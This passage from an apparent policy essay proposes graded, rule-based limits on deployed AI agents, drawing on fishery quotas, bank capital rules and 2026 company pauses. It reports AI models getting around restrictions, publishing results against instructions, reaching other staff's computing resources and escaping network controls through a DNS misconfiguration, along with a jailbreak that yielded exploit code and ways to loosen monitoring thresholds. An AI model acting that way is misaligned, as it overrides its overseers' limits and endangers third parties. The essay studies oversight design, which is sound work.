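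A limit that tightens gradually gives customers less reason to rush than a sudden ban, because they lose only minutes at first when the reference point is crossed. A developer could also apply a new limit to jobs already under way, so that customers would gain nothing by starting early. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent the rush too, but outsiders could not then scrutinize it.

Hui Chen, who helped develop the circuit-breaker model, advises regulators to set thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, Vereckey reports. A 5 percent fall is less unusual in China than in the United States, where the first halt comes at 7 percent and the next at 13. The coding agent's trigger likewise has to lie outside the ordinary variation in its counts. A second trigger should be far enough from the first that the first cut has time to work. If the developer halved the agent's hours on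 Monday and the second trigger were only one event higher, ordinary variation on Tuesday could end unattended use before anyone knew whether the cut had helped.

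## How far to tighten, and when to lift the limit

The comparison with fisheries is probably weakest on recovery, and this matters most for the release rule. A lower catch limit lets a fish stock recover because the remaining fish breed. If a coding agent deletes files outside its project, cutting its use reduces the number of harmful actions, which may be enough to justify the cut, but the fault remains until somebody finds and repairs it.

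Suppose the agent's rate rises from 1 to 4 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks. At 200,000 tasks a day, that means 8 a day instead of 2. The developer halves the number of tasks that customers may run, and the daily count falls to 4. Under a rule based on the count, this would qualify as a recovery, because 4 a day corresponded to the lower reference point at full use. If the developer then restored full use, the count would return to 8 and the developer would have to tighten the limit again. A rule based on the rate avoids this mistake, because the rate stays at 4 per 100,000 when use is halved.

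But even the rate can mislead if the restriction changes what the agent does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. If the coding agent misbehaved mainly after its fourth hour, a four-hour limit would bring its rate back to normal without fixing the fault. The developer would learn that the agent is safe for four hours, but not whether it is safe for eight. A sloping rule without a separate release rule would then restore the longer runs, the misbehavior would return, and the limit could keep tightening and loosening indefinitely.

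Blocking individual actions raises a similar problem. Marín and Chaudhary expect that when their controller tightens its thresholds and blocks more actions, an agent's recorded behaviour will move back toward its normal pattern. Their measure of drift could then improve even if the agent would still attempt the same actions. Counting blocked attempts as well as completed actions would help.

Reducing use does help a system recover in some cases. If human reviewers have fallen behind, giving the model fewer tasks lets them catch up. If users are sharing a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, closing new accounts may slow its spread. But most faults in a model aren't caused by overload or by something spreading between users.

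Restricting use also slows the collection of evidence for reopening. Suppose the developer will lift the limit after 1.4 million tasks with no more than 19 unauthorised actions. A repaired agent, which would average 14, has a 92 percent chance of passing, and an agent still at double its normal rate has a 5 percent chance. The test takes a week at full use, two weeks at half use and ten weeks at a tenth of full use. If the developer has withdrawn the agent, it collects no data from use. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to lift on evidence from use, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a small supervised trial or tests that repeat the original failures.

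### What a developer can restrict

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model already in use. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the coding agent.

| What the developer restricts | Examples from the list | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only an approved list | Unattended runs only for customers who check its logs |
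| Frequency | Cap the prompts or outside function calls in a given time | Fewer tasks per customer per day |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, limit its autonomy | Shorter unattended runs |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | No work on hospital records |
| Availability | Withdraw the model, power it off, or destroy it | Return to the previous version |

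Developers can combine these, and the best choice depends on how the harm occurs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest output filters against dangerous biological designs, and limits on how often people can use the model against misinformation, where the damage depends on volume. Halving use is a weak response to the first danger because a single answer could be enough to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, if more than 3 percent of a model's responses are unsatisfactory, it automatically shuts off for everyone except an approved list of essential users.

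### A stepped schedule from banking

Bank regulation has a stepped rule with published numbers. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, requires banks to hold capital of the safest kind, mainly shareholders' equity and retained profits, worth at least 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. On top of this minimum comes a capital conservation buffer of another 2.5 percent. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer may carry on its business as usual, but it has to limit dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* divides the buffer into four equal bands:

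| Capital ratio | Share of earnings the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No limit from this buffer |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 60% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 40% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | Nothing |

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, capital of €5.5 billion and earnings of €1 billion a year. It may pay out 20 percent of those earnings, so it keeps €800 million and its capital ratio rises to 6.3 percent. The next year it keeps €600 million and the ratio reaches 6.9 percent. The year after, it keeps €400 million and the ratio reaches 7.3 percent, which takes the bank out of the buffer.

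This bank recovers because the rule restricts the payments that would have drained its capital. The buffer works like a catch limit in this way, but a limit on AI use does not. A deployment limit would be more like the buffer if tightening it also forced repair, for example by barring new features for the agent until the developer had dealt with the cause. The error budget in *The CASE Framework* does a little of this by halting expansion once it is used up.

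The Basel Committee keeps the restrictions mild at the top of the buffer because it expects banks to fall into the buffer from time to time. If the restrictions there were severe, banks would treat 7 percent as the real minimum and avoid using the buffer. A developer has the same reason to make the first cut small. If crossing the lower reference point seriously hurt its business, the developer would be under pressure to keep the recorded rate below that point by any means.

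The payout limit depends only on a bank's capital ratio before the payment, so a bank slightly above 7 percent may make a payment that takes it into the buffer. Supervisors can set time limits case by case to discourage banks from staying in the buffer merely to compete. The US version, in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), uses a bank's buffer on the last day of one quarter to set its maximum payout ratio for the next. Banks therefore know their maximum payout ratio for the whole quarter, though their buffer may have changed by the end of it.

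### Steps, slopes and closures

For the coding agent, the same four bands could divide the range between the two reference points, 2 and 5. The illustrative hours below compare these steps with the original slope and with a rule that leaves the limit unchanged until 5, where it ends unattended use.

| Unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks | Slope | Steps on the banking pattern | Closure only |
|---|---|---|---|
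| 1.5 | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h |
| 2.5 | 6 h 40 min | 4 h 48 min | 8 h |
| 3 | 5 h 20 min | 3 h 12 min | 8 h |
| 4 | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 36 min | 8 h |
| 4.5 | 1 h 20 min | None | 8 h |
| 5.5 | None | None | None |

Copying the banks' percentages makes the first step harsh, cutting more than three hours as soon as the reading passes 2. A first step down to 7 hours would be closer to what the Basel Committee intends. The closure-only rule is the simplest to announce, but it wastes the warning from lower readings. It makes sense where no amount of use is safe once the fault appears.

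The slope has the smallest jumps in theory, but noisy readings can make them large. If the agent's true rate stayed at 3 per 100,000, it would average 6 events a day, and about 70 percent of days would have between 4 and 8, which would move the permitted time between 8 hours and 2 hours 40 minutes. With weekly readings, the permitted time would usually stay between about 4 and 6½ hours, which is still a nuisance for a customer planning an overnight job. Under the steps, the same weekly readings would give one of two limits in most weeks. For a limit that people have to plan around, a few modest steps based on weekly readings are probably better than a slope. A separate trigger can handle a sudden rise in events on the day it happens.

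### Lifting the limit at a better reading

A limit that tightens in steps can still switch back and forth when the true rate is close to a reference point. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means lifting the limit only at a better reading than the one that tightened it. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to keep the boiler from constantly starting and stopping.

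Suppose the coding agent still does 1.4 million tasks a week, because the limit affects only how long it runs unattended, and its true rate of unauthorised actions settles at exactly 2 per 100,000 tasks. It then averages 28 a week. If the developer tightens the limit after any week with more than 28 and loosens it after any other week, the limit will change about 26 times a year. If the developer loosens it only after a week with 21 or fewer (1.5 per 100,000), it will change about 9 times. Requiring two such weeks in a row reduces that to about once a year. Once the agent is repaired, this requirement adds little delay, because at the normal rate 97 percent of weeks have 21 or fewer.

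With hysteresis, two agents with the same reading can have different limits. An agent whose reading rose from 1 to 1.75 keeps its 8-hour limit, while one whose reading fell from 4 to 1.75 stays restricted. That seems fair, since the second agent recently had a fault that may still be there. But if 1.75 is the second agent's new normal rate, it may wait a very long time for two good weeks in a row.

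Regulators can also tighten and loosen limits at different speeds. The Basel rules include a second, countercyclical buffer, which national authorities raise when excessive lending builds up risk across the banking system. They announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, so that banks have time to raise capital, but a reduction takes effect at once, because banks short of capital in a downturn may stop lending. Limits on an AI agent should usually tighten at once and loosen only when evidence supports it, because late tightening lets harmful actions continue, while late loosening mostly inconveniences customers.

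A better reading still can't show whether the agent is fit for more freedom than it currently has. A release rule for the coding agent might therefore require four things:

1. Investigators find the cause and the developer repairs it.
2. The repaired agent passes tests based on the original failures.
3. The agent has two weeks in a row at or below 1.5 per 100,000 under the tightened limit.
4. The developer restores the hours in stages, for example from 2 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and then to 8, with at least a week of acceptable readings before each further increase.

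The stages address the fault that appears only after the fourth hour, because the agent would show it at the stage of 5 hours 20 minutes, before customers had the full 8 hours again. The first requirement needs an exception, because after a false alarm there is no cause to find. If a thorough search finds nothing, the developer could require four good weeks instead of two. A normal agent would meet that requirement on its first attempt almost 90 percent of the time, and an agent at double its normal rate almost never would.

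### A controller that can only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary's tighten-only controller, RiskGate, has no automatic release rule of this kind. They fear that an attacker could get the system to raise its drift threshold. Their formula for the safety margin is (threshold − drift) ÷ threshold, so with a threshold of 0.085 and drift of 0.080, the margin is nearly exhausted at 0.06. Doubling the threshold would raise the margin to 0.53, even though the agent's drift had not changed. They also argue that people can reverse a wrongly blocked action but not a wrongly allowed data theft.

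Marín and Chaudhary prove a theorem, which they call deliberately weak, that this controller always has a permitted move that leaves the agent either within its measured safety limits or switched off. The proof is short. The controller can keep the thresholds where they are until the agent reaches the edge of its limits, then stop it. Any system with a reliable off switch would satisfy the theorem. To show that an agent could stay within its limits and keep working, they would have to prove that tightening counteracts drift faster than drift accumulates. They only assume this, so the theorem doesn't solve the recovery problem.

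The paper reports no experiments, and its worked examples only put assumed numbers through the equations. In one, an agent that screens loan applications begins to block a minority group more often than other applicants. The controller intervenes at the 300th of 500 applications, 108 before a conventional statistical test would have raised an alarm, and the gap between the groups then stops widening. The early warning follows from the assumed numbers, but an experiment would need to test whether tightening halts the trend.

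A tighten-only rule also works badly when readings are noisy. If the developer applied it to the coding agent's daily readings, the permitted hours would depend on the worst day since somebody last reset the limit. Even at the normal rate, a year has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one day with seven or more unauthorised actions, and one such day cuts the limit to 4 hours or less. Without regular human review, customers would lose half their unattended time because of random variation.

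Besides people, a learning algorithm can loosen RiskGate's limits. It slowly adjusts the drift thresholds according to how well past ones performed. The algorithm loses two points for a false alarm and one for a missed anomaly, which favours looser thresholds and seems odd in a design meant to err on the side of caution. An attacker who could make valid alarms look false might still loosen the limits this way, though more slowly. For the coding agent, it seems best to let software tighten limits immediately and to require a named person to approve each loosening, with a deadline for reviewing each tightening so that false alarms don't restrict the agent for long.

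### How two withdrawn models came back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restored a model after withdrawing it. Neither company followed a published release rule, but both cases show what kind of evidence can replace data from ordinary use.

OpenAI's model was a general-purpose system designed to work alone for very long periods, and only a limited group inside the company could use it. It kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and once posted results on a public website after being told to share them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue.

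Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

Replaying old failures is a good way to address the shortage of data, because a developer can do it while nobody is using the model. But OpenAI's replay is weak evidence, because OpenAI published no counts and graded its own results. The model also doesn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in the same situation. In one of the missed cases, it tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. The attempt failed, but the coding agent's indicator should still count it. OpenAI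 has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, and each adjustment loosens them slightly and needs its own test.

The second withdrawal was more abrupt. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Any graded schedule depends on being able to restrict some users without shutting out the rest, and developers have to build the means to do this before a limit is triggered.

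The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

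Customers got back a more restricted model. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In effect, Anthropic and the government replaced a restriction on everyone with a narrower one on certain requests. This is often the best way to restore access, because it addresses the known fault while allowing most uses to resume.

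Whether the fault justified a shutdown is less clear. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that there is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such a scale could supply reference points for this kind of limit, but the limit would still need a schedule that sets the restriction for each score and the conditions for lifting it.

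### Published weights and dependent users

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A developer can stop offering such a model but can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so it needs to be cautious before it publishes the weights.

Published weights can also undermine limits on other models. In another of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a more capable, controlled model, and the developer of the controlled model has to withdraw it. The controlled model hasn't changed, and tightening its limit does nothing about the leaked one. The developer can return the controlled model to service only after strengthening its own defences.

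Withdrawing a model abruptly can itself do harm. It may break products that other companies have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. The problem grows the longer a model is in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals have used for a year would be much harder, and the pressure to override the rule would be much greater.

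Developers can prepare for this by agreeing on fallbacks with the customers who would suffer most, such as a previous model, ordinary software or human operators. They can also write the restrictions into contracts, so that they aren't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service. They can also exempt essential users from a shutdown, but attackers might then get access by breaking into those users' accounts. In the scenario with the leaked model, the developer cuts off its approved customers too for this reason.

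Customers who lose access may also move to a competitor. If 50,000 of the coding agent's daily tasks went to a competing agent with twice the rate of unauthorised actions, the developer would count fewer such actions, but the total across both companies would rise. Similarly, fishing boats shut out of one stock can move to another, which may be in worse condition.

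## Automatic response or human decision

A deployment limit works only if people apply it when it starts to cost them something. In 1989, for example, Canada's fisheries minister set the quota for northern cod at almost twice the level that the target allowed. The case for making the response automatic has four steps:

1. Tightening costs the decision-maker now, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other people.
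2. Someone who is free to choose at the time will therefore tighten too late, or not at all.
3. A rule agreed beforehand avoids this, because people choose it before the bill arrives.
4. When the bill does arrive, people will keep to the rule.

Suppose the coding agent's rate of unauthorised actions rises from 1 to 4 per 100,000 tasks, which adds 6 a day. Each one costs the developer $500 and other people $5,000, so the extra harm is $33,000 a day, of which the developer bears $3,000. A tighter limit would prevent all 6 but lose the developer $10,000 a day in sales (all figures are invented). Tightening would therefore save $23,000 a day overall, but the developer would be $7,000 a day worse off.

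The actual costs are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". The company's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Why a well-meaning decision-maker also gives way

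The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a policymaker can get a worse result by deciding afresh at each date than by following a plan, even if the policymaker wants what is best for society and understands how the economy works.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and a government could announce that it will never build dams to protect them. But once the houses exist, building the dams is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses.

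In their two-period model, the government chooses a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂, while the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. Society's welfare S depends on all four. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government that chooses afresh picks the best π₂ for the x₁ it finds. A government that planned from the start would also have considered how π₂ affects x₁, which adds this term to its calculation:

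∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The first factor is how strongly people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect, and the bracket is how much those decisions matter for welfare. Unless one of the two is zero, the policy that looks best in the second period differs from the one in the best plan.

The coding agent's customers could put its developer in the same position. Suppose the trigger fires once a year, and ignoring it would do $6 million of harm to outsiders. Cutting the agent's hours would cost customers $10 million if they have no fallback, but $3 million if they have spent $1 million on one. If the developer decides whether to make the cut only after the trigger fires, customers do best to skip the fallback, because the cut would then cost more than the harm and the developer would waive it. The total loss is $6 million. If customers know that the cut will happen,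 they buy the fallback and the total loss is $4 million.

The model supports the claim that a rule can work better than discretion, but only if people believe it will be followed. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that a legislature could delay new rules for two years before they take effect. Two years is far too long in AI, but requiring a developer to give even a month's notice before raising its own reference points would prevent it from rewriting the rule in response to a bad reading.

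### Reasons to leave the decision to people

Kydland and Prescott assume that the policymaker knows how the economy works, but nobody knows AI systems that well. For example, a rule based on what customers' agents do will not react when agents in an internal test attack another company, but a person can stop the test.

The indicator can also be wrong. In 2018 ICES advised that boats should catch no more than 318,403 tonnes of Northeast Atlantic mackerel in 2019, 42 percent less than it had advised for 2018. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on 653,438 tonnes. In May 2019 ICES found that its model gave too much weight to data from tagged fish, and it raised the advice to 770,358 tonnes. The catch the governments had agreed on, against the original advice, was below this corrected figure. A fully automatic rule would have cut that catch by about half because of an error in the assessment.

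Tightening limits when others don't may also achieve little. A country that cuts its mackerel catch while its neighbours don't will lose income, and the stock may decline regardless. An AI developer that restricts its agent may lose customers to a less careful competitor. This is probably the best argument for discretion, because solving the problem would require an agreement that covers the competitors, not just better data or more honest decision-makers.

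### Mackerel quotas above the advice

The mackerel fishery also shows what can happen when such an agreement is incomplete. The fish migrate through the waters of the UK, Norway, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. For years the governments accepted a total catch in line with ICES's advice but couldn't agree on how to divide it. Each set its own quota, and together the quotas exceeded the total.

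| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | Catch of about 755,000, or 31 percent more |
| 2026 | 174,357 | Four governments agreed on 299,010, or 71 percent more |

The 2026 agreement covered the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland, but not the EU. It set a catch about 60 percent below that of 2025, so the advice clearly influenced the governments even though they didn't follow it. But every overshoot leaves fewer fish, and the rule then prescribes a deeper cut, which is harder for governments to accept. By 2026, full compliance would have meant cutting the catch by 77 percent in one year.

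A rate-based limit on AI agents would avoid the dispute over shares. Fishing nations have to divide a fixed total, whereas every developer could have the same reference points of 2 and 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks without taking anything from the others. Developers would still have to agree on what counts as an unauthorised action. A developer that broke the agreement would still gain customers, so the limit would reduce the mackerel problem but not eliminate it.

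### Weak banks and the law

American banking law has a stronger rule, since banks can't opt out of it and a regulator can close them. In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which bases what regulators must do on how much capital a bank has.

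One of the measures is the leverage ratio, a bank's core capital divided by its assets. In the original schedule, a bank below 4 percent is undercapitalised. It has to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricts its growth and dividends. Below 3 percent, regulators have to take further action. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership, which means the government takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it up.

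The 2008 financial crisis tested the system. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

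Capital is a lagging indicator because a bank's reported capital falls only after it admits that its loans have gone bad, so the rule started late even where regulators followed it exactly. GAO also found that examiners had often noticed trouble well before capital fell but hadn't always acted firmly. The binding rule was tied to capital, and regulators had broad discretion over how to respond to earlier signs. For AI, this is a reason to attach automatic responses to leading indicators such as unauthorised actions, even though they give more false alarms.

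Officials can also help a bank avoid the rule. In May 2008 a senior regulator allowed the mortgage lender IndyMac to count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the highest capital category on paper. IndyMac failed that July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general later uncovered the backdating.

The rule may have been useful despite the insurance fund's losses. A crisis of that size would have caused losses under any system, and nobody knows how long regulators would have kept failing banks open without a deadline. The evidence suggests that legal force makes people more likely to obey a rule, but not that it makes the rule take effect early enough.

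### Overrides with limits

Regulators can override the banking deadline if they document why another course would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which pays when a bank fails, agrees. The override expires after another 90 days unless they renew it, and after roughly nine months the law requires receivership unless the bank meets strict conditions.

Fisheries managers use a similar provision called an exceptional-circumstances clause. The simulations behind a harvest control rule cover a limited range of conditions, so each year scientists check whether the real stock is still inside that range. The commission for southern bluefin tuna, for example, looks for survey results outside the simulated range, missing data, or catches well above the limit. The rule applies unless scientists find such a problem, in which case they judge how serious it is and may advise a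 different catch.

Such a clause answers the objections about bad data and unforeseen situations without giving up the rule. It depends on keeping two kinds of reason apart. A faulty log is a reason to doubt the reading, whereas lost revenue is only a reason to dislike the response. An override clause for the coding agent could have these terms:

- People may tighten the limit further at any time, but may waive a tightening only if they have evidence that the reading is wrong or that the situation lies outside what the rule's designers tested.
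- Someone who does not answer for the agent's sales signs the waiver and records the reasons.
- The waiver lasts three days, and the developer can renew it only twice.
- The developer publishes every waiver, with the reading that it set aside.

Publication makes it possible to compare the number of waived alarms with the expected number of false alarms. A running total of the agent's unauthorised actions would trigger a false alarm about once every 59 weeks, so a developer that waived three alarms in six months would either have set the trigger badly or be excusing real deterioration.

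The clause does not address the competitive disadvantage of tightening alone, but a separate provision in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, does. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must acknowledge this publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These are real restrictions, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

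### What developers' frameworks prescribe

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Most of the thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft, for instance, uses this kind because it is more flexible while the science is at an early stage.

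The table compares four companies' frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The company frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026), the safeguards OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025).

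| Framework | Indicator | Numerical threshold | Prescribed action | Who decides | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities and overall risk, assessed in regular risk reports | None | Publish the assessment; delay development only in narrow circumstances | Anthropic's leadership | Leadership's judgment |
| OpenAI | Internet contact by a model in training | A single detected contact | Work stops automatically | Software; staff can also order a stop | None reported |
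| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | None published | Put safeguards in place before release | Internal governance bodies | Approval of a safety case |
| xAI | Restricted questions answered; dishonesty on a test | Below 1 in 20; below 1 in 2 | Deploy only if scores are within the limits; possible shutdown in an emergency | xAI | A more targeted fix, after a shutdown |
| EU Code | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Must be measurable; developer sets the value | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if risk is unacceptable | Developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | A new assessment that finds the risk acceptable |

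Only xAI gives percentages that a developer could monitor over time, and both concern a model's behavior rather than its capability. They come closest to the reference points of a harvest control rule. But they are conditions for deployment, not a schedule for cutting back use, and a model could answer dishonestly 49 percent of the time on the test and still pass. METR quotes the framework as listing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so it hardly binds the company.

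OpenAI's trigger is the most automatic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) adds that if the control system fails, the models it controls stop producing output, which is a sound way to treat a missing reading. But the trigger protects against escape during training and does not adjust customers' use.

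OpenAI relies on people for most other decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders who would have to tighten deployment limits are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

The EU's Code has the broadest range of responses, from restricting a model to recalling it. Its requirement that tiers be measurable could lead developers to publish actual numbers. As METR notes, each developer must also define at least one tier that its model hasn't yet reached. However, the developer can still set that tier far beyond the model's current level.

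California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This gives their promises legal force, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Some have written separate documents to meet the legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can break its strictest promises at less legal risk if they appear only in the voluntary document.

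### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped an if-then commitment to pause deployment and, if necessary, training. Anthropic now says it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. It separately sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped when it wrote the first version of the policy in 2023. A single company probably couldn't reach the highest levels of security that the old policy required. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

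The first reason is a better argument for improving the indicator than for abandoning the commitment. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a line could add a buffer and require safeguards earlier. The concern about competitors is more serious, because better measurement wouldn't remove it. Governments make the same argument when their neighbours overfish, and it may well be correct. But the concern was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A pledge that holds only while others cooperate should include that condition from the start, so that customers and governments don't rely on more than the company is offering.

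The revision took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, whereas Kydland and Prescott recommended amending rules slowly. The revision is evidence against the assumption that developers will keep their own rules when those rules become burdensome. It doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful in practice, since later that year the company held back several models though no pledge required it to.

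### Did any pause in 2026 follow a threshold?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026 are the best available test of whether thresholds caused restraint. OpenAI's pause in August comes closest to showing that they did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches a "Critical" capability level, even while the model is still in development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet that threshold in cybersecurity, as well as its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

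SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a late phase of training that rewards good results) for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand, so it was partly following a rule. But the threshold was defined in words rather than as a number, and the company chose how long to pause. Because the attack happened at nearly the same time, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

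The September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

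The rules came afterwards. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this. By November it also had the automatic stop for internet contact, which matches what went wrong in September. It seems sensible for people to use their judgment in the first case and for the company then to automate the response to the next, but this means each kind of failure has to happen once before there is a rule for it.

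InfoQ reports that OpenAI also decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety requirements. Anthropic delayed the public release of some new models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable systems. It also limited internal use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The delay over classifiers resembles a response to an indicator of safeguard failure. Anthropic was following a rule if it set the standard before it saw the results, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

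Anthropic then postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive and not a response to any security incident or credible concern about one. So by Anthropic's account, no indicator triggered this delay either.

None of these decisions followed a published numerical threshold. They show that companies can act at their own discretion, because both accepted setbacks that no rule required. However, OpenAI paused training twice only after its agents had already got out of their test environments, and a graded rule is meant to respond to smaller signs before that point. Both companies also kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and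 Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the training delay.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the leaders of both companies asked for common rules. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They would define these thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will always require some judgment.

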